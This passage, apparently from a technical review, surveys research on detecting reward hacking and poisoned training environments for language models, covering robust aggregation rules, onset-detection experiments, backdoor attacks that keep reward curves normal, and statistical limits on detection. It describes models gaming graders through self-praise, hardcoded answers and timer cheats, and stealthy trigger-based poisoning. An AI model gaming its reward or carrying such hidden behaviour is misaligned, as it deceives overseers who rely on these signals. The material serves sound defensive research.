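The assumption that honest workers estimate the same gradient is a much bigger problem, because a laboratory buys different environments to teach the model different things. When all the contributions are at right angles to each other, the squared distance between any two is the sum of their squared norms, so the shortest contribution always has the lowest Krum score. Krum would therefore choose the environment that was teaching the model least. If any environment had produced no gradient at that step, Krum would choose it and the model would learn nothing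 from the step.

The median has a similar effect on rare skills. Suppose one of 50 environments teaches the model to read an uncommon file format, which requires changing weights that the other 49 barely affect. The median change for those weights is close to zero, so the model never learns the skill. In the example with five workers, the number 5 could equally have come from an attacker or from the only environment that teaches something new.

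*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) showed that these rules can fail without any attacker. In one experiment, 20 honest workers trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the workers had different data. The model reached 98.8% accuracy with averaging, but only 89.9% with Krum and 80.4% with the median. The models trained with the robust rules learned the most common digits but little about the rest. When all the workers had similar data, accuracy was at least 97.7% with every rule.

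An attacker can make this worse. In another experiment, 5 of 25 workers were hostile and copied one of the honest workers. Averaging still reached 92.7% accuracy, but Krum fell to 37.3%. The rules are also not reliable when workers have similar data. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small, consistent deviations by 20% of workers could defeat Krum, the trimmed mean and a combination of the two, and could implant hidden behaviour without reducing accuracy.

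### Repairs for workers with different data

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a simple fix called bucketing. The server puts the gradients into random groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. The variance among the averages is smaller than among the original gradients by a factor of $s$, but one hostile worker contaminates its whole group's average. If one of 50 environments is hostile and the groups have 5 members each, one in ten averages is contaminated instead of one in 50 gradients.

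With bucketing, Krum and a version of the median that uses whole gradients satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat x - \bar x \rVert^2 \le c\,\delta\,\rho^2$$

where $\hat x$ is the rule's output, $\bar x$ the honest average, $\delta$ the hostile share, $\rho^2$ the expected squared distance between two honest gradients, and $c$ a constant. Krum needs a hostile share below a quarter, and the median below a half. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that when honest workers differ, no rule can always reach the exact optimum.

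This guarantee is of little use if environments differ as much as those in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Suppose the contributions from $n$ environments are orthogonal and each has norm 1. The squared norm of their average is about $1/n$, and $\rho^2$ is 2. With one hostile environment, $\delta$ is $1/n$, so the bound on the squared error is $2c/n$. Even if $c$ were 1, the guarantee would allow a squared error twice the squared norm of the whole update.

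Later papers have improved the theory without removing this dependence on how much honest workers differ. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slightly modified Krum satisfies a robustness bound whenever fewer than half the workers are hostile. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that MultiKrum, a popular extension of Krum, is robust, and tightens the bounds for Krum.

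A laboratory could reduce the differences by applying a robust rule only within a peer group, such as environments for fixing bugs in Python. It could also train on all the environments and use the rule only to flag those it would have rejected. A false alarm would then take some review time without preventing the model from learning a skill.

Centred clipping, another rule that Karimireddy and colleagues tested, may suit mixed environments better. It starts from a guess at the average and shortens, rather than discards, any gradient more than a set distance from that guess. Without attackers it matched plain averaging at 98.8%, and with the five copying workers it reached 91.5%. A rare skill would take longer to learn under this rule but would not disappear. Clipping limits how far one environment can move the model in a single step, but an attacker who stays within the limit can still push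 the model in the same direction at every step.

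## Controlled experiments: detectors tested where the onset of hacking is known

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when the model starts to cheat, so researchers can't measure how well a detector finds that moment. Some therefore plant a flaw themselves or choose a loophole whose use they can check. In their experiments, they can sometimes use a jump in reward to decide where to look, but the detectors that identify the cheating also use the model's outputs, its actions or the grader's internal state.

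Researchers ran such experiments before they applied them to language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave simulated agents a slightly wrong reward and tracked the correct one separately. In one simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The aim is a short average commute, but the agent earns reward for a high average speed. Small models merged, but larger ones stopped on the ramp because merging slows the other cars. Stopping raised the average speed, but the stopped car never completed its commute.

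This change of behaviour came suddenly as the models got bigger, and the faulty reward rose just as it would have if the driving had improved. The shift appeared between models of different sizes, so it is not evidence that the reward curve of a single run jumps when hacking begins.

Pan and colleagues also proposed a detection task. Given a trusted agent and an unknown one, the detector has to decide whether the unknown agent behaves abnormally. Their own detectors compared the probabilities that the two agents gave to each possible action. Because these detectors needed a trusted agent and access to the unknown agent's behaviour, they could not work from reward alone.

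### A grader with a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training set-up called CHERRL for tasks where a language model does the grading. One grader scores each answer against a list of criteria. A second grader checks only whether the answer has a particular feature, and adds a bonus if it does:

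$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The model trains on $J_{\text{biased}}$, and the researchers can also see $J_{\text{clean}}$.

The experiments tested four biases, each towards one feature of the answer: particular words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise or a fixed layout. Each run trained Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) with one bias, on either instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) or medical questions (HealthBench), for eight runs in total. In six of them the model learned to exploit the bias, and the rewarded score kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell.

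To date the onset, Wang and colleagues tracked the gap between the rewarded score and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that have the feature, each averaged over five steps. The onset is the first step at which both reach their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, ranging from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15 to 30% for the share, and took the most common result.

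The gap is the average bonus per answer. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers received the bonus, and a gap of 0.12 means that 24% did. The onset therefore marks when the feature becomes common, which may be before or after true quality stops improving.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 threshold pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
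| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, is above 1 if good answers are more likely than bad ones to have the feature, and below 1 if they are less likely. Within each set of tasks, runs with lower odds ratios began hacking later. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with good answers if the two often occur together. If so, the easiest flaws to discover are also among the hardest to see in a reward curve, because the model finds them early, while genuine improvement is still raising the reward. However, six runs of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule.

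In every run except the one with the fixed layout, the feature became at least 40 percentage points more common in the 100 steps after hacking started. If that held for all answers, the bonus would add 0.2 to the average reward. A CUSUM could easily detect a rise of that size against an accurate forecast of honest reward. But the clean score was levelling off or falling at the same time, so the total could keep rising at about its usual pace.

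The fixed layout spread much more slowly. Its share among top-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. The same rise across all answers would add only 0.05 to the average reward. This layout seems to have been hard for the model to produce. When the researchers asked for it directly, the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The size of the bonus did not reliably predict how soon a hack would spread. On the medical tasks, the favoured words reached a 20% share at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, step 93 with 0.5 and step 80 with 1.0. The fixed layout reached the same share at around step 170 with all three bonuses.

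Hacking also did damage that the rewarded score did not show. Wang and colleagues tested each model on a benchmark of the skill it was trained on. All six hacked models did worse than a model trained without the bias, and four did worse than the original model before any training.

No hacking appeared in the remaining two runs, which rewarded a warm closing on the instruction tasks and a fixed layout on the medical ones. The rewarded and clean scores stayed close together. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover them in time. No monitor of the training record could have found these two grader flaws, because the model never exploited them, though a longer run or a different model might have.

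### Finding the onset in the training log

Wang and colleagues then tested whether detectors could identify the onset of hacking from the log. The detectors had no access to the clean score or the bonus. Most received the step, task, answer, score and grading criteria for each rollout.

Their own detector is an AI agent called RHDA. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature occurs at several steps, and then searches more closely around the steps where the count rises. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on several models. They also tested two fixed monitors, which read the model's reasoning and answers for three rollouts at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. Only one of the monitors was given the score.

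| Detector | Average error in runs where it raised an alarm (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 0 of 6 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 45 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 46 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 70 | 0 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor without the score | 72 | 3 of 6 |
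| Fixed monitor with the score | 100 | 3 of 6 |

RHDA came closest. Most of its error with Qwen3.5-plus came from the run with the fixed layout, where it chose step 383 instead of 301. The change was so gradual that step 383 is still within the range of possible onsets.

The fixed monitors missed all three medical runs, whether or not they were given the score. A medical answer that ends with a friendly phrase looks normal when read alone. The evidence of hacking is that such endings went from rare to ubiquitous, which a monitor can't detect if it judges each step separately. The difference between the two monitors' average errors means little because repeated trials of either one typically varied by more than 100 steps.

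More flexible agents made a different mistake, which was to react to changes in formatting and length that came before the planted hack. Claude Code with Opus dated the layout hack to step 121, 180 steps too early, and Claude Code with Haiku dated the self-praise on medical tasks 302 steps too early. Models also change their style during honest training, so an agent looking for suspicious changes will usually find some.

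We can't tell from this experiment how often that would cause false alarms, because the detectors ran only on the six hacked runs. The two runs without hacking would have been a natural test. RHDA is cheap, at roughly $0.05 per run, so checking 5,000 logs of this size would cost about $230. But if it wrongly flagged 5% of sound environments, people would have to review about 250 of them.

The errors in the table are also not detection delays, because the detectors ran after training had finished and could use hundreds of steps of obvious cheating to learn what to look for. In a development trial with another model, RHDA compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It detected the hacking but dated it to step 631, the end of the run, although it began at step 116. A live monitor at step 120 would have had far less evidence to use.

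A detector can correctly identify when a hack began and still misdiagnose it. RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B dated the onset of one self-praise hack to within a single step but described the hack as a formatting template, so a grader repair based on that description would have addressed the wrong problem.

Every detector that Wang and colleagues compared read text. None used reward alone, and none was a change-point test. Their results are good evidence that access to the score did not make a weak monitor effective, but they don't show how a well-tuned CUSUM would have performed on the same logs.

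### How much the onset varies between repeats

The experiments behind SimHack, the simulator that forecasts the onset of hacking, are a good test of whether a model that hacks an environment in one run will do the same in the next. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs of models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming tasks, with more than 19 million rollouts.

Each task had one of two loopholes. In the first, the prompt mentioned a function that would test the solution but didn't show that function. The model could write its own version, and the grader accepted code that passed the model's tests. In the second, the grader accepted code even if it passed only the examples printed in the task, so the model could hard-code those answers instead of solving the problem. In both cases, cheating earned the same reward as a correct solution.

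Deng and colleagues therefore labeled the rollouts by running the code on separate tests and, for the first loophole, also examining the tests the model had written. Some rollouts with correct solutions still counted as hacks because the model had also written tests that would accept wrong answers, but these hacks did not increase the reward.

Each of the eight recipes that SimHack forecast also had ten real runs. Using half of these runs to predict the other half gave an average error of 23.5%, but the error varied widely between recipes. It was 9% when tasks came in order from easy to hard, and 45% when the tasks that the starting model hacked most often came last.

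One recipe had an error of exactly zero for both the real runs and SimHack. Hacks presumably never reached half of the rollouts in its runs, and in such cases the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without this recipe, the average error rises to 26.9% for the real runs and from 11.3% to 12.9% for SimHack, so SimHack's error is still clearly lower.

These are errors in medians of five runs, and single runs vary more. Under a rough normal approximation, the standard deviation of a single run's onset is about 40% of the average. If the average onset is step 200, hacking would begin before step 120 or after step 280 in about a third of runs. A laboratory that watched an environment closely only around the step where hacking began in the last run would often miss the onset in the next one.

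Models that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the onset, so the starting model's behaviour did not reliably predict when it would come. The onset tended to come earlier when easy tasks were placed first and when each task had more rollouts, probably because more rollouts gave the model more chances to stumble on the cheat. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four task orders that should delay hacking. In real runs, the onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones.

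SimHack also estimates how much a rewarded hack on one task encourages hacking on others. In the task it ranked first, one rollout hardcoded the answers for three inputs and returned zero for everything else. Hardcoded answers were at first less common than ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples, but they eventually dominated training. If these estimates are right, hacking may become most visible on a different task from the one where the model learned it. An alarm on one supplier's environment could therefore come from a flaw in another's.

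A laboratory cannot fit SimHack from reward curves alone. It must already have runs in which every rollout is labelled as correct, a hack or neither. The method also covers only loopholes that the laboratory knows about and can check for.

### Leaps in reward as a trigger

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closest to using a reward jump as an alarm in *CUDA-L1*. They trained a model to write programs for graphics processors (GPUs), with a reward based on how much faster each program ran than a reference version. In their initial training, 82 of the 250 programs cheated the timer by moving work onto a parallel queue that it didn't measure. The apparent speedup over the whole set was 18 times.

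Li and colleagues fixed the timer and added a check for other cheats. When the reward jumps sharply, a second language model reads the program and decides whether it exploits the grader. The software helps this model by looking up the three most similar cases in a growing collection of known cheats.

The leap in reward alone would not be enough to identify hacking, because legitimate programs can also produce leaps. One ran 64 times faster than its reference version by replacing a full matrix multiplication with a much simpler calculation that gave the same result. After training, the median speedup was 1.42 times, but the largest was 120 times. This design uses the reward to select which programs to read, and the code to determine whether they are hacking.

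If a program is more than 3 times as fast as the reference, or more than twice as fast as the previous record, the software also times it on another GPU of the same type and accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This removes errors caused by an unstable GPU. It would not catch the parallel-queue trick, which should distort the timing equally on both GPUs.

Comparing each reward with the previous record has another weakness. If the first cheat goes undetected, it sets a new record, and later cheats of the same size no longer count as leaps. Small cheats may never count as leaps. Li and colleagues also learned from GitHub users about a trick in which the program returned a placeholder and postponed the real calculation until the timer had stopped. Their own checks had apparently missed it.

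They also clipped normalised rewards at 1.5 to limit the damage a hack could do before anyone caught it. With ordinary group normalisation, a single success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of 3.87, so clipping cuts its weight by about 60%, whether the success came from a hack or a legitimate solution.

The leap check was a safeguard in a working project, so neither the onset of hacking nor the number of cheats it missed is known. It is still a practical example of dividing the work between a statistic that takes few resources and a reader that takes more.

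### Testing the grader and its internal state

*Detecting proxy gaming in RL and LLM alignment via evaluator stress tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) describes evaluator stress tests, which are used to look for the flaw in the grader directly. The tester changes something that shouldn't matter, such as an answer's formatting, and checks whether the score changes. In CHERRL, deleting a sentence of self-praise would lower an answer's score by 0.5 points even though its content stayed the same.

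This method can expose a flaw from a single answer, without reward history. The laboratory needs the text and a grader it can run again, and somebody has to think of the right changes to try. According to Wang and colleagues, the tests so far cover agents that aren't language models, and language models trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They do not cover the kind of training in CHERRL.

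In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) examined the grader's internals instead. Their grader, InfoRM, is a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It reduces each answer to a short list of numbers and is trained to keep only the information that helps predict those preferences.

The detector first records these numbers for answers that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. For each later answer, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance $D$ from the earlier ones, the measure that card-fraud researchers used to compare an account with its peers. If the earlier answers roughly follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, then

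$$D^2 \sim \chi^2_d$$

which gives a p-value for each answer. The detector flags answers with a p-value below 0.01, and the share of flagged answers measures how severe the hacking is.

Miao and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. The flagged share stayed low early in training, then rose sharply in runs where hacking developed. Hacked answers were much farther from the earlier answers than normal ones were. GPT-4 labeled answers as hacked based on excessive caution, repetition and missing the point. The experiment therefore shows agreement between the detector and GPT-4, but the onset of hacking was not independently known.

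The pattern also depended on the special reward model. In an ordinary one, the outliers were more scattered and often weren't hacked answers, so a laboratory couldn't simply add this test to its existing graders. The test might also flag new skills as hacking, because a model that learns to complete long programming tasks should write things that look very different from its earlier work.

Where such a signal works, it has a large statistical advantage over reward. Suppose the flagged share rises from 1 to 5%, with 64 independent rollouts per step. A CUSUM set for that shift, with the threshold of 9.2 used earlier, would detect it in 3 or 4 steps. Detecting the same 4-point rise in a pass rate of 30% would take about 39 steps. A count that is normally close to zero has little noise, and honest learning may not change it. RHDA gets a similar advantage when it counts a suspicious phrase, but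 it must first read enough answers to identify the phrase.

In CHERRL and SimHack, which have the clearest definitions of onset, cheating increased the model's reward every time. Training therefore encouraged the model to cheat as often as possible, and the researchers could define onset by how common cheating had become. Someone who deliberately poisons an environment could reward the unwanted behaviour only when a rare trigger appears, so that behaviour might never become common enough to have an onset in this sense.

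## Poisoning experiments: what shows in the reward curve and what does not

Researchers who plant backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on) usually report whether the attack worked and whether the model still does well at its normal tasks. These results are enough to reconstruct part of what a laboratory would have seen in its reward record, and in most published experiments it would have seen very little sign of the attack.

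### A backdoor from 200 tasks

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, trained five language models on sets of 8,000 maths, 13,000 science or 10,000 programming tasks, and added 200 poisoned tasks to each set. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.) They did not change the grader. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave at least one harmful answer in eight attempts for 61 to 76% of harmful requests, compared with 11 to 26% for models trained only on the unpoisoned tasks. Without the trigger, the two groups of models scored about the same on safety tests.

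The average reward over the whole run did not differ significantly between poisoned and clean training. The poisoned tasks made up only 2.4% of the maths set, so even if their pass rate had gone from 0 to 100%, the overall average would have risen by 2.4 points, spread over five epochs. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks also barely changed, with differences ranging from −0.4 to +1.4 percentage points across the 15 combinations of model and subject.

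The standard deviation of rewards on the 200 poisoned tasks did drift down as the harmful behaviour became more common, but only someone who already knew which tasks were poisoned could have plotted them separately. If all 200 had come from one small supplier, that supplier's curve would have shown the same drift. A reviewer might well have ignored it, because the standard deviation also falls on any sound task that the model is mastering. For a pass-or-fail reward, it falls from 0.5 to 0.3 when the pass rate rises from 50% to 90%.

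Larger training sets would make such an attack even harder to see in the reward curve. Guo and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned tasks worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes. If that holds at a much larger scale, 200 poisoned tasks among a million could still work while moving the overall average by at most 0.02 points. Reading the tasks may be more promising than watching the rewards, because this trigger needs long instructions, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge makes it easier to find.

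### Attacks on game-playing and control agents

Most earlier experiments used small agents that learn to play video games or control simulated vehicles and robots. Researchers usually call an attack stealthy if the agent's normal return, its total reward over an episode, stays close to that of an unpoisoned agent. They therefore design their attacks to preserve this return, which is what a reward curve plots.

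*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) tested an attack of this kind in six environments. The trigger worked every time, and the agents' average return was at least 96.5% of normal. In the environment with the lowest return, the standard deviation was 25 points, so a 3.5% loss would have been far too small to notice. Cruder attacks were easier to see. One older method cut the return in a car-racing game to 27% of normal.

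The individual rewards were much more revealing than the returns. In the game Q\*bert, natural rewards lie between 0 and 1, but SleeperNets and an older attack produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) points out that a simple check for impossible values would catch both attacks with no false alarms. A laboratory should therefore log the minimum and maximum reward for each environment as well as the average. The paper also presents an attack that stays within the permitted range. This attack worked every time in five of seven environments at the higher of two poisoning rates, and its rewards in Q\*bert looked just like natural ones.

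Both papers assume that the attacker can alter data on the training machine after an episode ends, which a supplier normally can't do. A laboratory could look for this tampering by logging rewards when the grader issues them and again when the update uses them, then comparing the two logs. This would help only if the attacker couldn't also edit the logs.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, studied an attacker who is much more like a supplier. The attacker writes the simulator in which the agent trains, but can neither change the rewards nor see them. The table gives average returns after training, with the standard deviation for unpoisoned agents in brackets:

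| Task | Unpoisoned return | Poisoned return | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (simulated robot) | 1,736 (95) | 1,628 | 92% |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 2,085 (287) | 2,322 | 94% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −5.4 (1.5) | −5.1 | 99% |
| Intersection (driving robot) | 238 (2) | 227 | 92% |
| Waiter (serving robot) | 441 (19) | 393 | 93% |
| Q\*bert | 17,322 (1,773) | 18,052 | 99% |
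| Frogger | 380 (89) | 480 | 99.9% |
| Pacman | 629 (237) | 592 | 99% |
| Breakout | 477 (9) | 466 | 98% |

The poisoned agents did better than the unpoisoned ones on four tasks and worse on five, so the direction of the change would not have helped a detector. The largest drop was 11%, on the serving task, where the poisoned agents' returns had a standard deviation of 89. These figures don't rule out a temporary dip earlier in training.

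If its only simulator is poisoned, the laboratory has no clean version to train on, so it would not have the column of unpoisoned returns for comparison. The paper concludes that no existing defence applies directly, and recommends open-source or in-house simulators whose code the laboratory can inspect.

*Fox in the Henhouse* describes another supply-chain attack, in which the victim trains alongside an agent that someone else built. The attacker has no access to the victim's rewards and corrupts 3% of the data. Activating the backdoor reduces the victim's returns by 80%, but that drop would come too late to serve as a warning during training.

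All these agents learned a single task from scratch. The experiments show that a poisoned environment can leave normal returns almost intact, but they provide little evidence about how often this would happen with a large language model.

### A grader with a hidden preference

*Insider Training*, by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, reports a 2025 experiment with a malicious grader at LASR Labs, a London research programme. The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model to give short answers, while the grader secretly added a point for praising a chosen subject, either turkeys or the United Kingdom, and subtracted one for criticising it. The model learned to favour the chosen subject even when only 25% of the 500 training prompts were poisoned.

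They then tested whether filters could find the poisoned prompts before training. A word-frequency filter looked for words that were unusually common compared with a clean dataset, and a semantic filter looked for prompts with unusual meanings. The table gives the share of poisoned prompts that each method caught, followed by the share of sound prompts that it wrongly flagged:

| Method | Turkeys, 25% poisoned | UK, 25% poisoned | UK, 50% poisoned |
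|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic filter | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
| Word-frequency filter | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Language model as judge | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Random removal | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |

The semantic filter caught about 85 of the 125 poisoned turkey prompts but only about 8 of the 125 poisoned UK prompts. A likely reason is that 2.2% of ordinary prompts mention the UK, compared with 0.1% for turkeys. Even the best result would be hard to use when poisoning is rare, because false alarms would far outnumber correct detections, as in the earlier example of 10 poisoned environments among 5,000.

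False-alarm rates also changed when the data changed. Draganov and colleagues ran the filters on a dataset of harmful requests, the kind that developers use to teach models to refuse. The dataset wasn't poisoned, but it was unusual compared with the reference data. With the target false-alarm rate set to 10%, the word-frequency filter flagged 77.6% of the prompts and the semantic filter flagged 13.6%.

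The preference for the subject was weaker after filtering in nearly every reinforcement learning run. In the UK runs, however, removing prompts at random had about the same effect, so chance differences between runs may explain the improvement.

None of these filters used rewards, so the experiment did not test reward monitoring. Checking the logged rewards might have exposed the attack. The legitimate reward for short answers depended only on the number of tokens, so a laboratory could have recalculated it from the saved answers and subtracted it from the logged total. The remainder, after allowing for another grader that scored coherence, would have been the hidden bonus, though few real graders are as easy to replicate as the one for length.

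### Models that improve under random rewards

Some models improve even when their grader is badly corrupted. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

The effect depends heavily on the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards did little for a Llama model and eventually made it worse. It attributes the Qwen result to the model having already seen the benchmark. As evidence for this, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that when given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of them and Llama could complete 3.8%.

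Shao and colleagues instead attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model and can amplify habits it already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Contamination can't fully explain the gains that Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found on newly generated maths problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. One partly trained model rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but its average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points.

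Better benchmark scores are weak evidence that a grader works. A laboratory that tests a supplier's tasks by comparing models trained with and without them could approve a supplier whose rewards are meaningless. When rewards are meaningless, the reward curve doesn't show the model's progress either. For example, if the grader flips a fair coin, the curve stays at 50% whether the model gets better or worse.

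A coin-flip grader does show up in the breakdown by task, because every task has the same expected pass rate. With 16 rollouts per task, the number of passes would have a variance of 4 across tasks. In a sound environment with the same average, where per-task pass rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the variance would be about 19. Most of the detectors discussed so far flag too much variation, so they would miss a grader that produces too little.

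### A limit on every test

A general result limits what any statistical test can achieve, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of the reward record if an environment is sound, and $Q$ the distribution if it is poisoned. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of possible records:

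$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A\ |Q(A) - P(A)|$$

A test raises an alarm when the record falls in some set $A$ of suspicious records. Its false-alarm rate is $P(A)$, and its power, the chance that it detects a poisoned environment, is $Q(A)$. The gap between the two can't be larger than the largest gap over all sets, so

$$\text{power} \le \text{false-alarm rate} + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If poisoning leaves the distribution of rewards unchanged, the distance is zero. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate then has at most 1% power, which is no better than flagging 1% of environments at random.

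Averaging or plotting the rewards cannot increase the distance, because any test that uses a summary can also be run on the full record. The distance can increase if the record includes more information, such as task labels or the length of each rollout.

Suppose a trigger appears independently in one of every 1,000 rollouts. A poisoned record of $n$ rollouts can differ from a sound one only if at least one rollout contains the trigger, so

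$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le 1 - 0.999^n$$

For one step with 64 rollouts, this is 6.2%. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate therefore has at most 7.2% power.

This bound is generous, because it allows for the possibility that one triggered rollout is enough to expose the attack. With a pass-or-fail reward, a triggered pass looks like any other pass. Suppose the normal pass rate is 30%, every rollout with the trigger passes, and the poison has no other effect on the rewards. The average pass rate then rises from 30% to 30.07%. The table uses a normal approximation and a 1% false-alarm rate:

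| Rollouts | Limit if one triggered rollout could expose the attack | Limit for pass-or-fail rewards | Power of the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7.2% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 7.1% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 20% | 3.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 56% | 21% |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Reliably detecting the shift in this example would take about 10 million rollouts from one environment, nearly twice the 5.3 million in DeepSeek's whole run. It would also require knowing the normal pass rate almost exactly, but Khatri and colleagues found a 2-point variation between repeated runs, which is nearly 30 times the shift.

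Knowing the trigger would make detection far easier. If the laboratory looked only at rollouts with the trigger, four passes out of four would be enough for an alarm at the 1% level, since a sound environment would have a 0.8% chance of producing them. It would take about 4,000 rollouts to get four with the trigger. A laboratory that didn't know the trigger could test 1,000 candidate features with a Bonferroni correction. It would then need ten passes out of ten, which would take about 10,000 rollouts.

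This search works only if the real trigger is among the candidates. It would also raise false alarms, because sound tasks that share a feature are often easier or harder than average. For instance, tasks that mention a particular programming language may have a high pass rate because the model is good at that language.

### Which poisons should leave a mark

Whether a poison is visible depends mostly on how much reward it adds and how many rollouts it affects:

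| Poison | Environment's reward curve | Finer breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for something very easy | Rises faster than its peers | Same pattern on the affected tasks |
| Exploit that the model finds suddenly | Jumps | Shows which tasks jumped |
| Impossible tasks that pass | May look normal | Any pass is a warning |
| Poison in a small share of tasks | Looks normal | May show in those tasks |
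| Hidden bonus from a grader | Rises, as in honest learning | Shows if the laboratory can recalculate the proper reward |
| Rare trigger | Changes too little to detect | Shows only if the laboratory looks for the right feature |
| Correct reward for behaviour the task left open | Looks normal | Looks normal |
| Altered content with unchanged scores | Looks normal | Looks normal |

The easy rewards near the top of the table can do severe damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model collected reward, but its true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in clean training. The model did not exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time.

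Sudden exploits don't appear in every run. In another study from the survey, ten runs on the same maths tasks differed only in their random seed, and five of them collapsed into exploiting the grader, mostly with empty answers. One run without a jump in reward is therefore weak evidence that an environment is sound.

Impossible tasks give the clearest signal because an honest model can't pass them. A laboratory could add a few impossible tasks of its own to an environment and watch for any passes. If the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers, 16 rollouts have a 97% chance of including at least one pass. This test would not expose a grader that accepts wrong answers only on the supplier's own tasks.

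A steady excess reward can be hard to see. Gupta and Joshi describe programming tasks whose weak tests accepted some incorrect programs. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, so a change-point detector would have found no change. Peer comparison might also have missed the excess, since a detector in the invented peer group described earlier could reliably flag a fault only if it added about 11 points. These weak tests were accidental, but a deliberate fault of the same size would look the same in the rewards.

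The last two rows of the table are the most worrying for anyone who relies on reward statistics, because the distance between the sound and poisoned records can be zero. Suppose a task asks for working code without saying which cloud service to use, and only one company's service works in the environment. The model may learn to prefer that company everywhere, even though the grader has scored every program correctly. A supplier could also change the text or images that the model sees without changing any score. When the distance is zero, a better detector would not help, and the laboratory would have to look at the tasks, the model's outputs or its behaviour after training.

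The table also applies only to attackers who do not try to evade a particular detector. An attacker who did try could make a visible poison harder to detect, which would move it further down the table.

No published study appears to have tested whether monitoring reward by supplier can detect poisoned environments in language model training. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of grader errors in environments where language models act as agents, the kind that laboratories now buy in large numbers. In a fairly simple first experiment, researchers could divide the sound tasks from Guo and colleagues' experiment among 40 imaginary suppliers, assign the 200 poisoned tasks to one of them, and repeat the training several times with and without the poison. They could then count how often each detector flagged the supplier of the poisoned tasks and how often it flagged a sound one.

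## Theory of the adaptive adversary: imitation and slow poisoning

An attacker who knows that a laboratory watches reward curves can design the attack to evade the detector. The detection rate on old attacks is then a poor guide to future performance, because the attacker will change the attack whenever the laboratory changes the detector. A more useful measure is how much harm an attack can do without raising an alarm.

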